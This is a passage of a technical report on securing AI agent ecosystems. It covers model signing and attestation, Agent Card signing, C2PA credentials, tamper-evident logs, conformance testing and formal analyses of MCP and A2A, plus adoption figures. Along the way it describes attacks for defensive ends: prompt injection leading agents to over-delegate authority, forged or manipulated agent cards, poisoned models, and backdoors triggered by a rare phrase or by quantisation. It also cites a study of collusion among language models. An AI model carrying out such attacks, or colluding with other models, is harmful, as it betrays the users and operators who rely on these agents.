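Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, 198 had usable files. None of these recorded everything an outsider would need. GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can affect the result, so publishers would have had to record them elsewhere.

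The conversions are often repeatable in practice. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four fairly well-documented repositories. They couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone, but after adding two missing settings they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor and five on another. They also tested a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tried and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. The setting was still not the default in September 2026.

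Checking a random sample of a file takes less work, but it is poor at finding small changes. If an attacker alters *m* of a file's *N* blocks, and the user recreates *k* blocks chosen at random, the chance of catching the change is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In a file of a million blocks, a user who checks 10,000 has a 1% chance of finding a single altered block. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend repeating the whole conversion where possible.

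#### Origins and components

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a signed record of how a file was built, including the sources and settings. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends putting this record in a statement that names the file, and the statement in a signed envelope. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement gives the file's hash as well as its name, so nobody can attach a clean build record to a different model. SLSA's general fields could hold quantisation settings, but Liu and Tsai want a version for quantised models that makes those fields compulsory.

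A bill of materials lists what a product contains. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats, and both can describe models and datasets. SPDX added fields for AI in version 3.0, which is newer than the ISO edition, so a supplier that cites only the ISO number hasn't shown that its list covers training data.

In the Internet-Draft *Cryptographic attestation for AI model lifecycle* (2026), Sharif objects that both formats record a model's history without any cryptographic verification. Suppliers can fix this fairly easily, because Sigstore's signing tool Cosign works with both. It is harder to check that the record is complete, because the signature will still be valid if the model's maker leaves out, for example, a dataset of stolen passport scans.

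### Messages and Agent Cards

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https", stops outsiders from changing a message on its way to the airline. The airline's certificate also lets the travel agent confirm that it has reached the airline's domain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate doesn't show who built the agent at that address or what code it runs. The protection ends where the connection ends. If the company's gateway decrypts messages to inspect them, a fault there could change a €640 fare to €460, and TLS wouldn't reveal the change.

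An Agent Card can carry its own signature, which stays with the card when a directory or cache stores a copy. *Card Signing*, from the makers of the AG2 agent framework, explains that signing is useful because a substituted card could send the travel agent to a different server or drop a login requirement.

Under A2A 1.0, the airline first puts the card into a canonical form, which fixes details such as the order of the fields, so that both sides hash the same bytes. It then signs the card in the JSON Web Signature format. According to Ghumare, the client finds the right key through two values, `kid`, which identifies the key, and `jku`, which gives its address. A forger could put the address of their own key in a fake card, so the travel company should accept keys only from addresses it has already approved.

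Signing cards is optional, and so is checking the signatures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the assurance they provide a baseline rather than a guarantee. An attacker can alter a card and delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will still use it. The company should therefore reject unsigned cards from any airline that it knows signs them.

The owner of a card can also sign false claims. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) collected 310 public cards and used them to work out ten kinds of manipulation, such as misstating what an agent can do. It also built a checker that combines fixed rules with a language model. With the best model, the checker caught 97.0% of the attacks inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Even at those rates, as with guard models, most flags would be wrong if only one card in 1,000 were manipulated. Attackers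 who know how the checker works might also evade it more often than the researchers' own examples did.

The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow, which rely on TLS. If the travel company wants proof of an offer for use in a dispute, it should ask the airline to sign the offer.

### Images, video and documents

Content Credentials are signed records embedded in a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, maintains the specification. For example, if a hotel creates a picture of a room with an AI tool that supports the specification, the tool records that AI produced the picture, adds the time and its own name, and signs the record. If the hotel later crops the picture in an editor that also supports the specification, the editor adds the change to the history. A provider could use such records to help meet the AI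 Act's marking duty, though the Act doesn't name a format.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it is intact, even if its signer is unknown, and "trusted" if its signer is also on C2PA's official trust list. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, so products that still sign under it need to move to the official one before their certificates expire.

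C2PA also launched a conformance programme in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. LinkedIn, YouTube and the US Department of Defense's media service display the credentials, and C2PA announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, because taking a screenshot or exporting the file through software that drops metadata removes it. C2PA suggests adding a hidden watermark and a fingerprint computed from the picture, either of which can be used to find the lost record. It acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or forge watermarks, and that fingerprints give only probable matches.

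C2PA (2025) also says that credentials don't establish whether the recorded information is true. A hotel could use a trusted camera to photograph a room in a nicer hotel and present it as its own, and the credential would pass every check.

### Logs

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

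Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose the second entry in the travel agent's log records a payment of €640, and someone changes it to €460. This changes *h*₂, which changes *h*₃, and so on to the end. An auditor who kept a copy of the original last hash can see that it no longer matches the log.

An auditor who has only the log can't detect a changed entry, because whoever changed it can recalculate all the later hashes. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain. The company should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Even then, the chain can't reveal a payment that the software never logged. Neither MCP nor A2A requires such a log.

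The outsider could be a public service. The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) sets out how such a service should operate. The company signs a statement, for example that its log ended with a certain hash on 5 December, and submits it. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to a transparency log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later confirm that the service recorded the statement.

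*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines this design, which the IETF has published as RFC 9943. The programming interface is less mature. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) was still in its tenth draft in May, and that draft expires on 14 November. A buyer should therefore test whether a client built for one SCITT service works with another. The receipt doesn't show that a statement is true, because the service cannot check what the travel agent did.

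### Running systems

A company that uses a model as an online service doesn't have the model's files, so it can't hash them. Remote attestation gives it signed evidence of what the supplier's computer has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read or change.

1. The customer sends a fresh random number.
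2. The chip hashes the software it has started. It signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones she expects. The random number shows that the evidence isn't an old copy.
4. If everything matches, she sends her data.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor (CPU) isn't enough. In confidential computing on GPUs, the GPU supplies evidence about its firmware and settings, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. NVIDIA introduced this with its H100 chips. The customer has to check the evidence from both processors, because otherwise a protected program could pass the customer's data to an unprotected GPU.

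The evidence usually covers the software that starts, but not necessarily the model. To include the model, that software has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the evidence. The customer also needs a list of correct hashes, which a supplier may not want to publish, and has to trust the chip maker and its hardware. Zou and colleagues treat the theft of keys from a chip as something their protocol can't prevent.

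Attestation could also help with the converted models described above. If nobody can repeat a conversion exactly, a protected chip could sign a statement of which program ran on which files. Liu and Tsai regard this as a fallback, because anyone can repeat a well-documented conversion without trusting special hardware.

### InterSAGE, a proposal to combine the checks

Most of these methods check one object at a time. InterSAGE, which Zou and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would combine several of them for exchanges between agents and attach the results to MCP or A2A traffic. A registry would sign an identity card tying each agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The card would also set an upper limit on what the agent may ever do. Each advertised skill would need a signed credential, so the airline's agent couldn't claim to handle group bookings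 without one.

When the travel agent contacted the airline's agent, each side would sign a fresh random number to prove that it held the key for its card. The session would then allow only what the airline's policy and both cards permit:

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(travel agent) ∩ *S*(airline's agent)

Both agents would record their actions in hash chains and sign every entry with a key held by a separate program, called the kernel. A model manipulated by a prompt injection could still take harmful actions within its permissions, but it couldn't rewrite earlier entries.

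The formula is awkward for delegation. The travel company contacts the airline because the airline can issue tickets and the travel agent can't. If "issue ticket" appears only on the airline's card, the session excludes it. The company would have to add that permission to the travel agent's card too, which formally gives the agent more authority than it needs.

**Zou and colleagues report no working implementation and no measurements.** They call their work a positioning paper and leave the software, formal proofs, speed tests and simulated attacks to later publications. They rate InterSAGE above its rivals, but they compare only the features of the designs.

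The way the two agents create a shared secret shows why the missing proofs matter. They hash the random numbers and signatures they have just sent each other, so anyone who read those messages could compute the same secret. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept all traffic, so the secret is safe only if something else, such as TLS, encrypts the exchange.

### From an unaltered model to a tested one

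CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A maker can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it. Liu and Tsai also cite attacks in which a model behaves normally until someone quantises it. The quantised copy would be dangerous even if the original's signature was genuine and the conversion was faithful.

Signed test results can narrow this gap. CoSAI's scheme allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, as well as its files and origins. A laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a certain hash obeyed 12 of 500 hidden instructions. If the attestation evidence from the supplier's computer contains the same hash, the travel company knows it is using the model that the laboratory tested. Comparing the hashes would expose a supplier that submits one model for testing and serves customers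 a cheaper one.

The statement should also include hashes of the agent's instructions, guardrail settings and list of tools, because a change to any of these can alter the agent's behaviour. Even then, the result covers only the attacks the laboratory tried. If someone trained the model to misbehave when its input contains one rare phrase, 500 test cases would probably not include that phrase.

Individual messages are harder to verify. Sharif reports that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version, so a company may be unable to prove which model wrote a disputed message. Such a signature wouldn't show that the message is true, since the airline's agent could validly sign an offer for twelve seats that don't exist. The signature would still help the travel company, because the airline would find it hard to deny having made the offer.

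## Testing implementations and finding what the protocols leave out

A valid signature on the airline's MCP server shows who published the software, but not whether it follows the MCP specification. Finding that out means testing the server against each requirement. A server can pass every test and still be unsafe, because the specification may not prohibit the unsafe behavior. Researchers have found quite a few missing rules in MCP and A2A, though some count as missing only by the researchers' own standards.

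### From a requirement to a test

MCP servers must reject a request whose headers name one tool and whose body names another. A tester can turn this requirement into a test in four steps:

1. Copy out the requirement and note whether it is a MUST or a SHOULD.
2. Work out what an outsider would see if the software broke it.
3. Send a request that names the fare search in the header and the payment tool in the body.
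4. Check that the server replies with the error code that the specification gives for this case.

If the server accepts the request, it violates the specification, and the airline has a bug to fix. But a server that charges a card twice after a dropped connection doesn't violate the specification, because MCP doesn't require servers to recognise a repeated payment. To cover this gap, the company can add a contract term or a guardrail, or propose a change to MCP.

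Some requirements fall in between, such as the duty to "sanitise" tool outputs, which the specification doesn't define.

### What MCP's conformance suite covers

The Model Context Protocol project now requires a file for each new standards-track proposal that changes observable behaviour, listing every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal. The file must link each one to a check or explain why there is none, either because the test software can't express the check yet or because an outsider couldn't observe the behaviour.

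For example, the suite fails a client that normalises the two issuer names in a login before comparing them. It doesn't check whether the authorisation server sends its issuer name, because it only reads the details that server publishes.

Failing a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning, and the suite can't check what appears on the employee's screen. A travel agent that buys tickets without asking could therefore get a perfect score. Advice on hardening software against attack is also exempt from the rule. The rule isn't retroactive, so older requirements have tests only where someone chose to write them. If a test and the specification disagree, the specification prevails.

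Anyone can run the suite. The documentation in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* has separate commands for clients and servers. The project also uses the results to grade its own code libraries, and Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these minimums:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new version comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
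| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No commitment |

The percentage leaves out experimental features and tests that are disputed or marked as pending. No tier requires extensions, so a Tier 1 library may not support Tasks, the extension the airline would want for a slow fare search. A library can lose its tier if tests on its latest stable release fail for four weeks.

A single pass rate can hide which parts of a library fail. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit in which the PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 involved OAuth logins. The airline could reasonably build a server with this library, but the travel company shouldn't use it for a client that has to log in. The PHP developers list these failures in "baseline" files of expected results, and a test run that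 uses such a file can pass even though the listed tests still fail.

Version 1.0 of the Ruby library passes every client and server test, according to Model Context Protocol. But it implements the June and November 2025 versions of the protocol, so those results don't cover the July 2026 changes.

Sometimes an implementation fails a test because the test is wrong. *Conformance Coverage*, which documents mcpkit, a separate MCP toolkit, lists 25 passes and one failure on the new messages without sessions, and traces the failure to the test.

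*Conformance evidence*, a test record for another MCP library, is a good model for suppliers. It gives the exact versions of the library and the test suite and the time of each run, and states that the results are not certification. The test suite was itself unfinished, at version 0.2.0-alpha.11 in August 2026. Buyers should ask suppliers for the same details, and also ask which protocol version they tested, whether they tested a client or a server, and which tests they skipped.

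### What A2A's test kits cover

A2A's main test suite is the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). It fetches an agent's card and tests what the card declares. The kit makes the streaming tests compulsory if the airline's card lists streaming and skips them otherwise. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* calls this a way to detect "false advertising".

The kit described there also checks that an agent gives equivalent results over every binding it declares. A test like this could catch the fault in Corti's product, where the HTTP binding reports a task as failed when it needs a login.

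A supplier that passed the kit in early 2026 may have passed tests for an older version of A2A, because the kit took a while to catch up with version 1.0. *A2A Java SDK for Jakarta 1.0.0.Alpha1 is released* (2026) reported in January that WildFly's library did not pass the kit, and that the kit's developers were still reworking it for the new version. The kit's main page still described version 0.3 in April, a month after 1.0 came out. By June, the instructions copied in SkillsMP's *run-tck* used the card fields of version 1.0.

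Under the newer instructions, failing a MUST requirement blocks compatibility, but failing a SHOULD requirement doesn't. The kit reports results for each requirement and each binding. The older edition also awarded levels. An agent could reach the "recommended" level, which the kit's page described as production-ready, while failing up to 15% of the tests for features declared in its own card.

The TCK tests one agent against the protocol's text. A2A Project's *ITK* (2026) describes a second kit, which the project started in May 2026 to test whether different agents work together. It passes messages through chains of agents that use different A2A libraries and versions. Ghumare calls this newer kit "the closest thing to a conformance suite", which overlooks the TCK. It does give better evidence than the TCK that a Python client can talk to a Java agent, although the libraries all come from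 one project.

Ghumare also recommends the A2A Inspector, a web page that shows an agent's raw messages beside a validation report. Developers can use it to quickly find mistakes in the agent's card, where he expects the first bug to be.

### Checking protocols against rules they never adopted

A conformance suite tests whether an implementation follows a protocol's rules, so it can't find rules the protocol is missing. Researchers look for those by writing down the properties they want and checking whether the protocol guarantees them. In March 2026, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) did this for MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol for code editors.

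They began with a model of six layers that a complete agent protocol should define, and compared all but the code-editor protocol with it.

| Layer | Protocols with a gap |
|---|---|
| Transport security | None |
| Message format | MCP and ANP |
| Sessions and recovery | All four |
| Identity, capabilities and trust | All four |
| Operations and consent | All four |
| Audit | All four |

Transport security is complete only because the protocols all use TLS, which is much older than they are. For the rest of the analysis, Zheng and Zhang set out eleven principles:

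| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every participant proves who it is |
| Capability attestation | A signature or similar proof ties a list of tools or skills to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation | An agent passes on no more authority than it has |
| Prompt integrity | Text from outside cannot change an agent's instructions |
| Consent | The user approves sensitive operations beforehand |
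| Audit | Every operation leaves a record |
| Safe failure | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credentials | Credentials stop working when a session closes |
| Wire format | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The protocol defines every state, including suspension and recovery |
| Composition safety | The other properties survive when a system combines protocols |

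Zheng and Zhang translated each protocol into TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system can behave. For MCP they extracted 37 requirements from eight documents. They then used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of actions in a small version of the system. Theirs had two or three agents and two capabilities. They wrote the principle on credentials as

session closed ⇒ credentials revoked.

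Opening a session, issuing a credential, and then closing the session could break this rule. If nothing in the protocol cancels the credential, the model checker reports these steps as a counterexample. Zheng and Zhang then repeat the steps on real software to see whether it has the same fault.

The researchers found 33 violations in the specifications. They checked only seven of the eleven principles for the Agent Communication Protocol, which failed four, so the 33 can't be read as a score out of 55 (five protocols times eleven principles). They also ran 42 tests on reference libraries and official servers, and say that these confirmed violations in working software. Readers can't tell how many of the 33 also appeared in real software, because the individual results are unpublished while some go through confidential disclosure to the maintainers.

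Many of the violations involve properties that the protocols don't require. Zheng and Zhang label each property according to whether the protocol requires it (MUST), recommends it (SHOULD) or doesn't mention it. Of the nine examples in their paper, two involve a MUST and three a SHOULD. The other four involve requirements that Zheng and Zhang added themselves. For example, A2A doesn't require limits on delegation, so they suggest reporting that finding as a feature request.

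Even an apparent breach of a MUST requirement can be debatable. Researchers found that MCP's reference library does not sanitise tool outputs. However, the specification gives that duty to servers, and a general-purpose library can't define clean output for every tool, such as one that returns fare offers. A developer who uses the library can still comply by adding the sanitising step.

Some of the principles are also cruder in the formal model than in prose. The audit rule compares the number of log entries with the number of messages, so a log of blank entries would satisfy it. The delegation rule compares the permissions an agent passes on with those it had originally, so it would flag a second agent for passing on a permission that the travel agent had given it, even if the employee had allowed this.

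The results are also getting old. Zheng and Zhang cite MCP's first version, from November 2024, and ran their tests before the July 2026 version, which removed sessions. The credentials rule, which relies on a session closing, would therefore need rewriting, perhaps around the expiry of tokens. The requirement to sanitise outputs and the recommendation to ask for consent remain, so those findings probably still apply. Zheng and Zhang also misname ANP as the "Agent Negotiation Protocol", and treat the Agent Communication Protocol as a developing standard seven months after it merged into A2A.

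They also found that the Agent Client Protocol doesn't restrict which files a coding agent can read and write, and doesn't require the agent to ask permission before running a tool. A company whose programmers use the protocol should limit the agent's access to files through the operating system.

### How two protocols can break a rule that each keeps

Suppose the travel company's host asks the employee to confirm every payment made through an MCP tool. As long as MCP tools are the only way to pay, no payment goes through without her confirmation. The company then adds a bridge, a program that passes work between MCP and A2A, and connects it to an expenses agent that can also pay. A2A doesn't require a person to confirm payments. The travel agent can now ask the expenses agent to buy the ticket without the employee ever seeing a confirmation screen, even though every message follows its protocol.

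The rule held at first because there was only one route to a payment. The combined system allows sequences of actions that neither protocol allows alone, so checking each one separately would never reveal the problem.

Zheng and Zhang built five models of combined systems and checked 21 rules in them, of which 20 failed. In some cases, a prompt injection in a tool's output led an A2A agent to pass on too much authority. In others, the bridge forwarded credentials or did things that neither protocol's log recorded. The worst results came from chains of MCP servers, in which one server passes calls on to another. All five rules failed for these chains, which they describe as the most widely deployed of the combinations they studied.

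The score of 20 out of 21 is less serious than it sounds, partly because the protocols have no rules for bridges, so the models include bridges that no careful developer would write. One of the rules also requires that a flaw in one protocol have no effect on the other, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a bridge. Still, a company can't rely on MCP and A2A to provide these properties. It should enforce its payment limit and confirmation at a point that every route has to pass through, such as the service that holds the card details.

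### What a fully compliant A2A agent can still get wrong

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) judges A2A 1.0 by its own security goals. It assumes that every agent follows every MUST and SHOULD rule and uses every optional safeguard, including signed cards. It counts something as a weakness only if it defeats a goal stated in the specification and no rule there prevents it.

The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements, of which 283 described how an exchange can move from one state to another. These became a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, from finding an agent to finishing a task. The models then searched the map for missing checks and tried to refute their own findings. Five runs produced 17 candidate findings, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16, accepting 11, rejecting four and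 finding one duplicate.

Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% (11 of the 15 distinct findings) and an F1 score of 84.6%. The formula for the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A precision of 73.3% gives a score of 84.6% only if recall is 100%, meaning that the method found every real weakness. Nobody knows how many weaknesses A2A has, so the precision is more useful than the score. The map seems to help. A language model given only the specification proposed nine attacks, but none survived the same checks, mostly because A2A's rules already prevented them. A full run with the map cost about $41 in model fees, so the maintainers could easily afford to repeat it for each new version.

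The 11 weaknesses fall into six groups:

| Group | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Unproven claims | Nobody verifies an agent's skills; the rules on which signing keys to trust are incomplete |
| Poor separation between clients | Conversations have no owner; simultaneous requests can interfere with a permission check |
| Permission that goes too far | Live updates can continue after the client loses access; an approval can cover more than the user intended |
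| Lost identity | Agents further down a chain can't tell who started the task |
| Unchecked data and addresses | Clients can't verify the pieces of a long result; agents don't verify who owns a notification address |
| Tasks that never finish | Agents can delegate in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

The lack of ownership for conversations is one of the two most serious gaps. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but it doesn't do this for the context ID that groups related tasks. Another customer who learned the context ID for the company's group booking could get answers based on that conversation, or influence later answers. The airline can prevent this now by recording who created each context and refusing access to everyone else.

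The other is the loss of identity along a chain of agents. Neither the user nor the service that issues credentials can see who is really asking for them, so a dishonest agent in the middle could collect credentials meant for someone else. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain, with credentials that work only for the intended agent. They tested this fix and two others in formal models. Each model contained a counterexample under A2A's current rules and none with the fix added.

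Lotfi and colleagues reported these two weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. They say they are working with the project's Technical Steering Committee on changes to the specification. Until those changes are released, companies have to address these weaknesses themselves. For example, the travel company can set a deadline for paused tasks and cancel any that pass it.

A maintainer could fairly object to parts of the list. Lotfi and colleagues treat a vague instruction to "leave it to the implementation" as a gap, but A2A's designers may have meant the airline to make those decisions. The difference hardly matters to a customer, who has to ask the airline what its agent does either way.

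### Weaknesses at setup, in operation and after updates

The conformance suites and studies above mostly examine software while it is exchanging messages. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) also covers what happens before and after. It compares MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP on twelve risks, four for each of the three stages of a system's life.

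| Stage | Risks |
|---|---|
| Setup | Weak identity checks; unprotected registration files; confusingly similar names; no basic security policy |
| Operation | Tools from unverified providers; leaks of data between tasks; excessive permissions; no limits on use |
| Updates | Old credentials that still work; a return to a vulnerable version; unverified update packages; uncontrolled changes in dependencies |

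Their method follows NIST's guide to risk assessment. They rate the likelihood and the impact of each risk from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiply them:

*R* = *L* × *I*

A result of 1 or 2 counts as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. If old credentials were moderately likely to survive an update (2) and could do severe damage (3), the risk would be 6, or high. The numbers come from expert judgement of the protocols' designs, since there were few public deployments and little incident data. They can help a company decide what to check first, but they don't show how often something will go wrong.

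Anbiaee and colleagues group the threats from earlier research into three classes: authentication and access control failures, supply chain tampering, and disruption of running systems. Most of that research concerns MCP and A2A. The lists of known threats for Agora and ANP are shorter mainly because fewer people have studied those protocols.

They also ran an experiment to measure how often an MCP host calls a tool from the wrong provider when several servers offer similar tools, under different rules for choosing between them. This error can happen because MCP does not require the host to verify which provider a tool belongs to. The travel company can avoid it by having its host select tools by both server and name.

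Anbiaee and colleagues use an MCP version number, "v1.2", that the project never issued, which leaves the reader to guess which text they examined.

### Whether voting and appeals belong in a protocol

In June 2026 Kang and Diponegoro examined whether the protocols let a group of agents make a decision together, such as whether a planned computer system meets a compliance rule. They scored five protocols on six functions, with 2 points for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none.

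| Function | MCP | A2A | Agent Communication Protocol | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Structured debate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording dissent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalation to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit and replay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total out of 12** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **2** |

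The paper contains some factual errors. It says Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but that happened in June 2025. It also refers to "MCP v1.1", another version number the project never issued, and gives it the date of the November 2025 version. These errors don't affect the scores, but the July 2026 version of MCP might, because MCP's only point rests partly on sessions, which MCP no longer has.

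The zeros for escalation seem harsh. A2A agents can pause a task for a person's approval, and MCP servers can send the user questions. Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP no credit for this because it has no rule about when a decision must go to a person. But they award partial credit for meeting part of a definition, and both features arguably meet part of the definition of escalation. With that credit, MCP and A2A would score 2 out of 12, which is still very low.

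These functions arguably belong in software above the protocol. Committees manage to vote by e-mail, for example, even though e-mail has no voting feature. Kang and Diponegoro largely agree. They call governance a missing layer above today's protocols and concede that companies can build it without the protocols' help, but they worry that each company will build a different version. To show that governance rules are needed, they cite an experiment in which such rules cut collusion among language models from 50% to 5.6%. The experiment also suggests that the rules can work without being part of MCP or A2A.

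They point out that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A in more than six months. A2A had in fact been public for 14 months by June 2026, which makes the absence more striking. The absence may be an oversight, but it seems at least as likely that few companies have agents that need to vote.

The reply is convincing for voting and dissent, because a bank's rules for a committee of agents would suit few other organisations, and the members can agree on them when they set the committee up. The reply is less convincing for human approval, which matters even between two agents. The airline and the travel company need to mean the same thing by "a person approved this", and they may have no software in common except the protocol.

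### Checking an MCP deployment

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security checklists, has a companion guide on applying its controls to MCP. The guide's measures include approved server lists, signed artifacts and refusal of new capabilities by default. These address problems that a conformance test would miss, and the travel company can try each one on a test system with payments disabled.

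| Measure | Problem it addresses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Approved server list | The agent connects to a server whose name resembles the airline's | Offer the host a harmless server that isn't on the list. It should refuse to connect |
| Signed artifacts | Someone alters the server software or an update | Change one byte in a copy of the package. The installation should fail |
| Refusal of new capabilities | A trusted server later adds a tool or rewrites a description | Add one tool to a test server and reword another. The model should see neither change |

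The list should identify each server by its address as well as its name, because names are easy to copy. For the third measure, the company can store a hash of each approved tool's name, description and inputs. Whenever the host fetches a new list of tools, it compares the hashes and withholds any new or changed tool until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer should look for instructions aimed at the model and for new powers, such as a payment field added to a search tool.

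A remote server can still change what a tool does without changing its description, so the hash would stay the same. The company should therefore repeat its test bookings regularly and keep the €800 limit in software that the airline doesn't control.

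## Measuring how widely the protocols and safeguards are used

Adoption matters to the travel company for two practical reasons. If most airlines already run MCP servers, it can connect to them without paying for custom software. If other companies have tested the guardrails on agents like its own, it can learn from their results. There is far more published data on protocol adoption than on guardrail testing, though the largest numbers are among the least useful.

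### What half a billion downloads count

As of July 2026, the MCP project's Tier 1 code libraries, which developers use to build clients and servers, had close to half a billion downloads a month. Model Context Protocol also reports that the TypeScript and Python libraries have each passed a billion downloads in total. Package registries count a download whenever a computer fetches a copy of a library, whether or not anyone then uses it.

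Suppose the travel company's developers change the agent's code 50 times a day, and each change starts an automated build on a clean machine that downloads the library again. Over 22 working days this produces 1,100 downloads, even if no employee has booked a trip with the agent. The count can also be too low. If the company installs the library from its own stored copy, a thousand employees could use the agent while the registry counts one download.

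Jones (2026), in *MCP is Growing Up*, a set of slides from the AAIF, gives earlier figures.

| Month | Library downloads |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 22 million |
| July 2025 | 45 million |
| November 2025 | 68 million |
| March 2026 | 97 million |
| July 2026 (the project's announcement) | Close to 500 million |

Downloads doubled about every five months up to March 2026, then grew roughly fivefold in four months. The number of organisations using MCP probably didn't grow that fast. The jump may have come from coding agents, which often work on temporary virtual machines and install what they need each time. The slides and the announcement may also count different libraries. On the same day as the announcement, Anthropic gave a lower figure of more than 400 million and called it a fourfold increase this year. Jones also reports 970-fold growth since the launch, but from only about 100,000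 downloads a month.

The downloads show that a great deal of software depends on these libraries, which gives many companies a reason to keep them working, but downloads don't measure how many companies there are.

### What the tools on MCP servers do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at the tools themselves. Stein started with 73,338 possible MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used a language model to discard entries that were documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

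The model then sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also classified servers by whether they give access to a narrow environment, such as one company's data, or an open one, such as the whole web. Six experts each checked the classifications of 100 servers and agreed with the model 72% of the time.

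Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Their monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, compared with 97 million library downloads the following month. This rough comparison suggests that many library downloads come from sources such as automated builds and private projects, rather than from people installing a published server.

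The number of published tools is also a poor measure of how much they are used. Tools from registered companies made up about 5% of the total, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Work like the travel agent's is still a small part of this, although the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

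Stein's best-known finding is that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24%.) Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose an airline publishes a server with one tool for searching fares and three for booking, changing and cancelling tickets. Each installation adds one use to perception tools and three to action tools, even if whoever installed it only ever searches. The 65% therefore measures what installed servers would let agents do, which still matters to anyone worried about prompt injection.

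Downloads also miss servers that run remotely, as an airline's probably would, and connectors that a chatbot's maker has already set up. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. To check this, Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers. IT tools made up 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data over-represent developers, but not by a huge amount.

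Claude's connector directory lists more than 950 servers, about a twentieth of the number in Stein's study. The directory is closer to everyday use because people can switch these connectors on inside a finished product, but it doesn't show how many people have done so. The travel company would learn more by asking its forty airlines whether they run an MCP server.

### How many companies use A2A

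A2A's supporters tend to measure its adoption by counting partners. According to Rijo, Google named more than 50 technology partners when it announced the protocol in April 2025, nearly six weeks before the first numbered version was available. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reported that the total had tripled.

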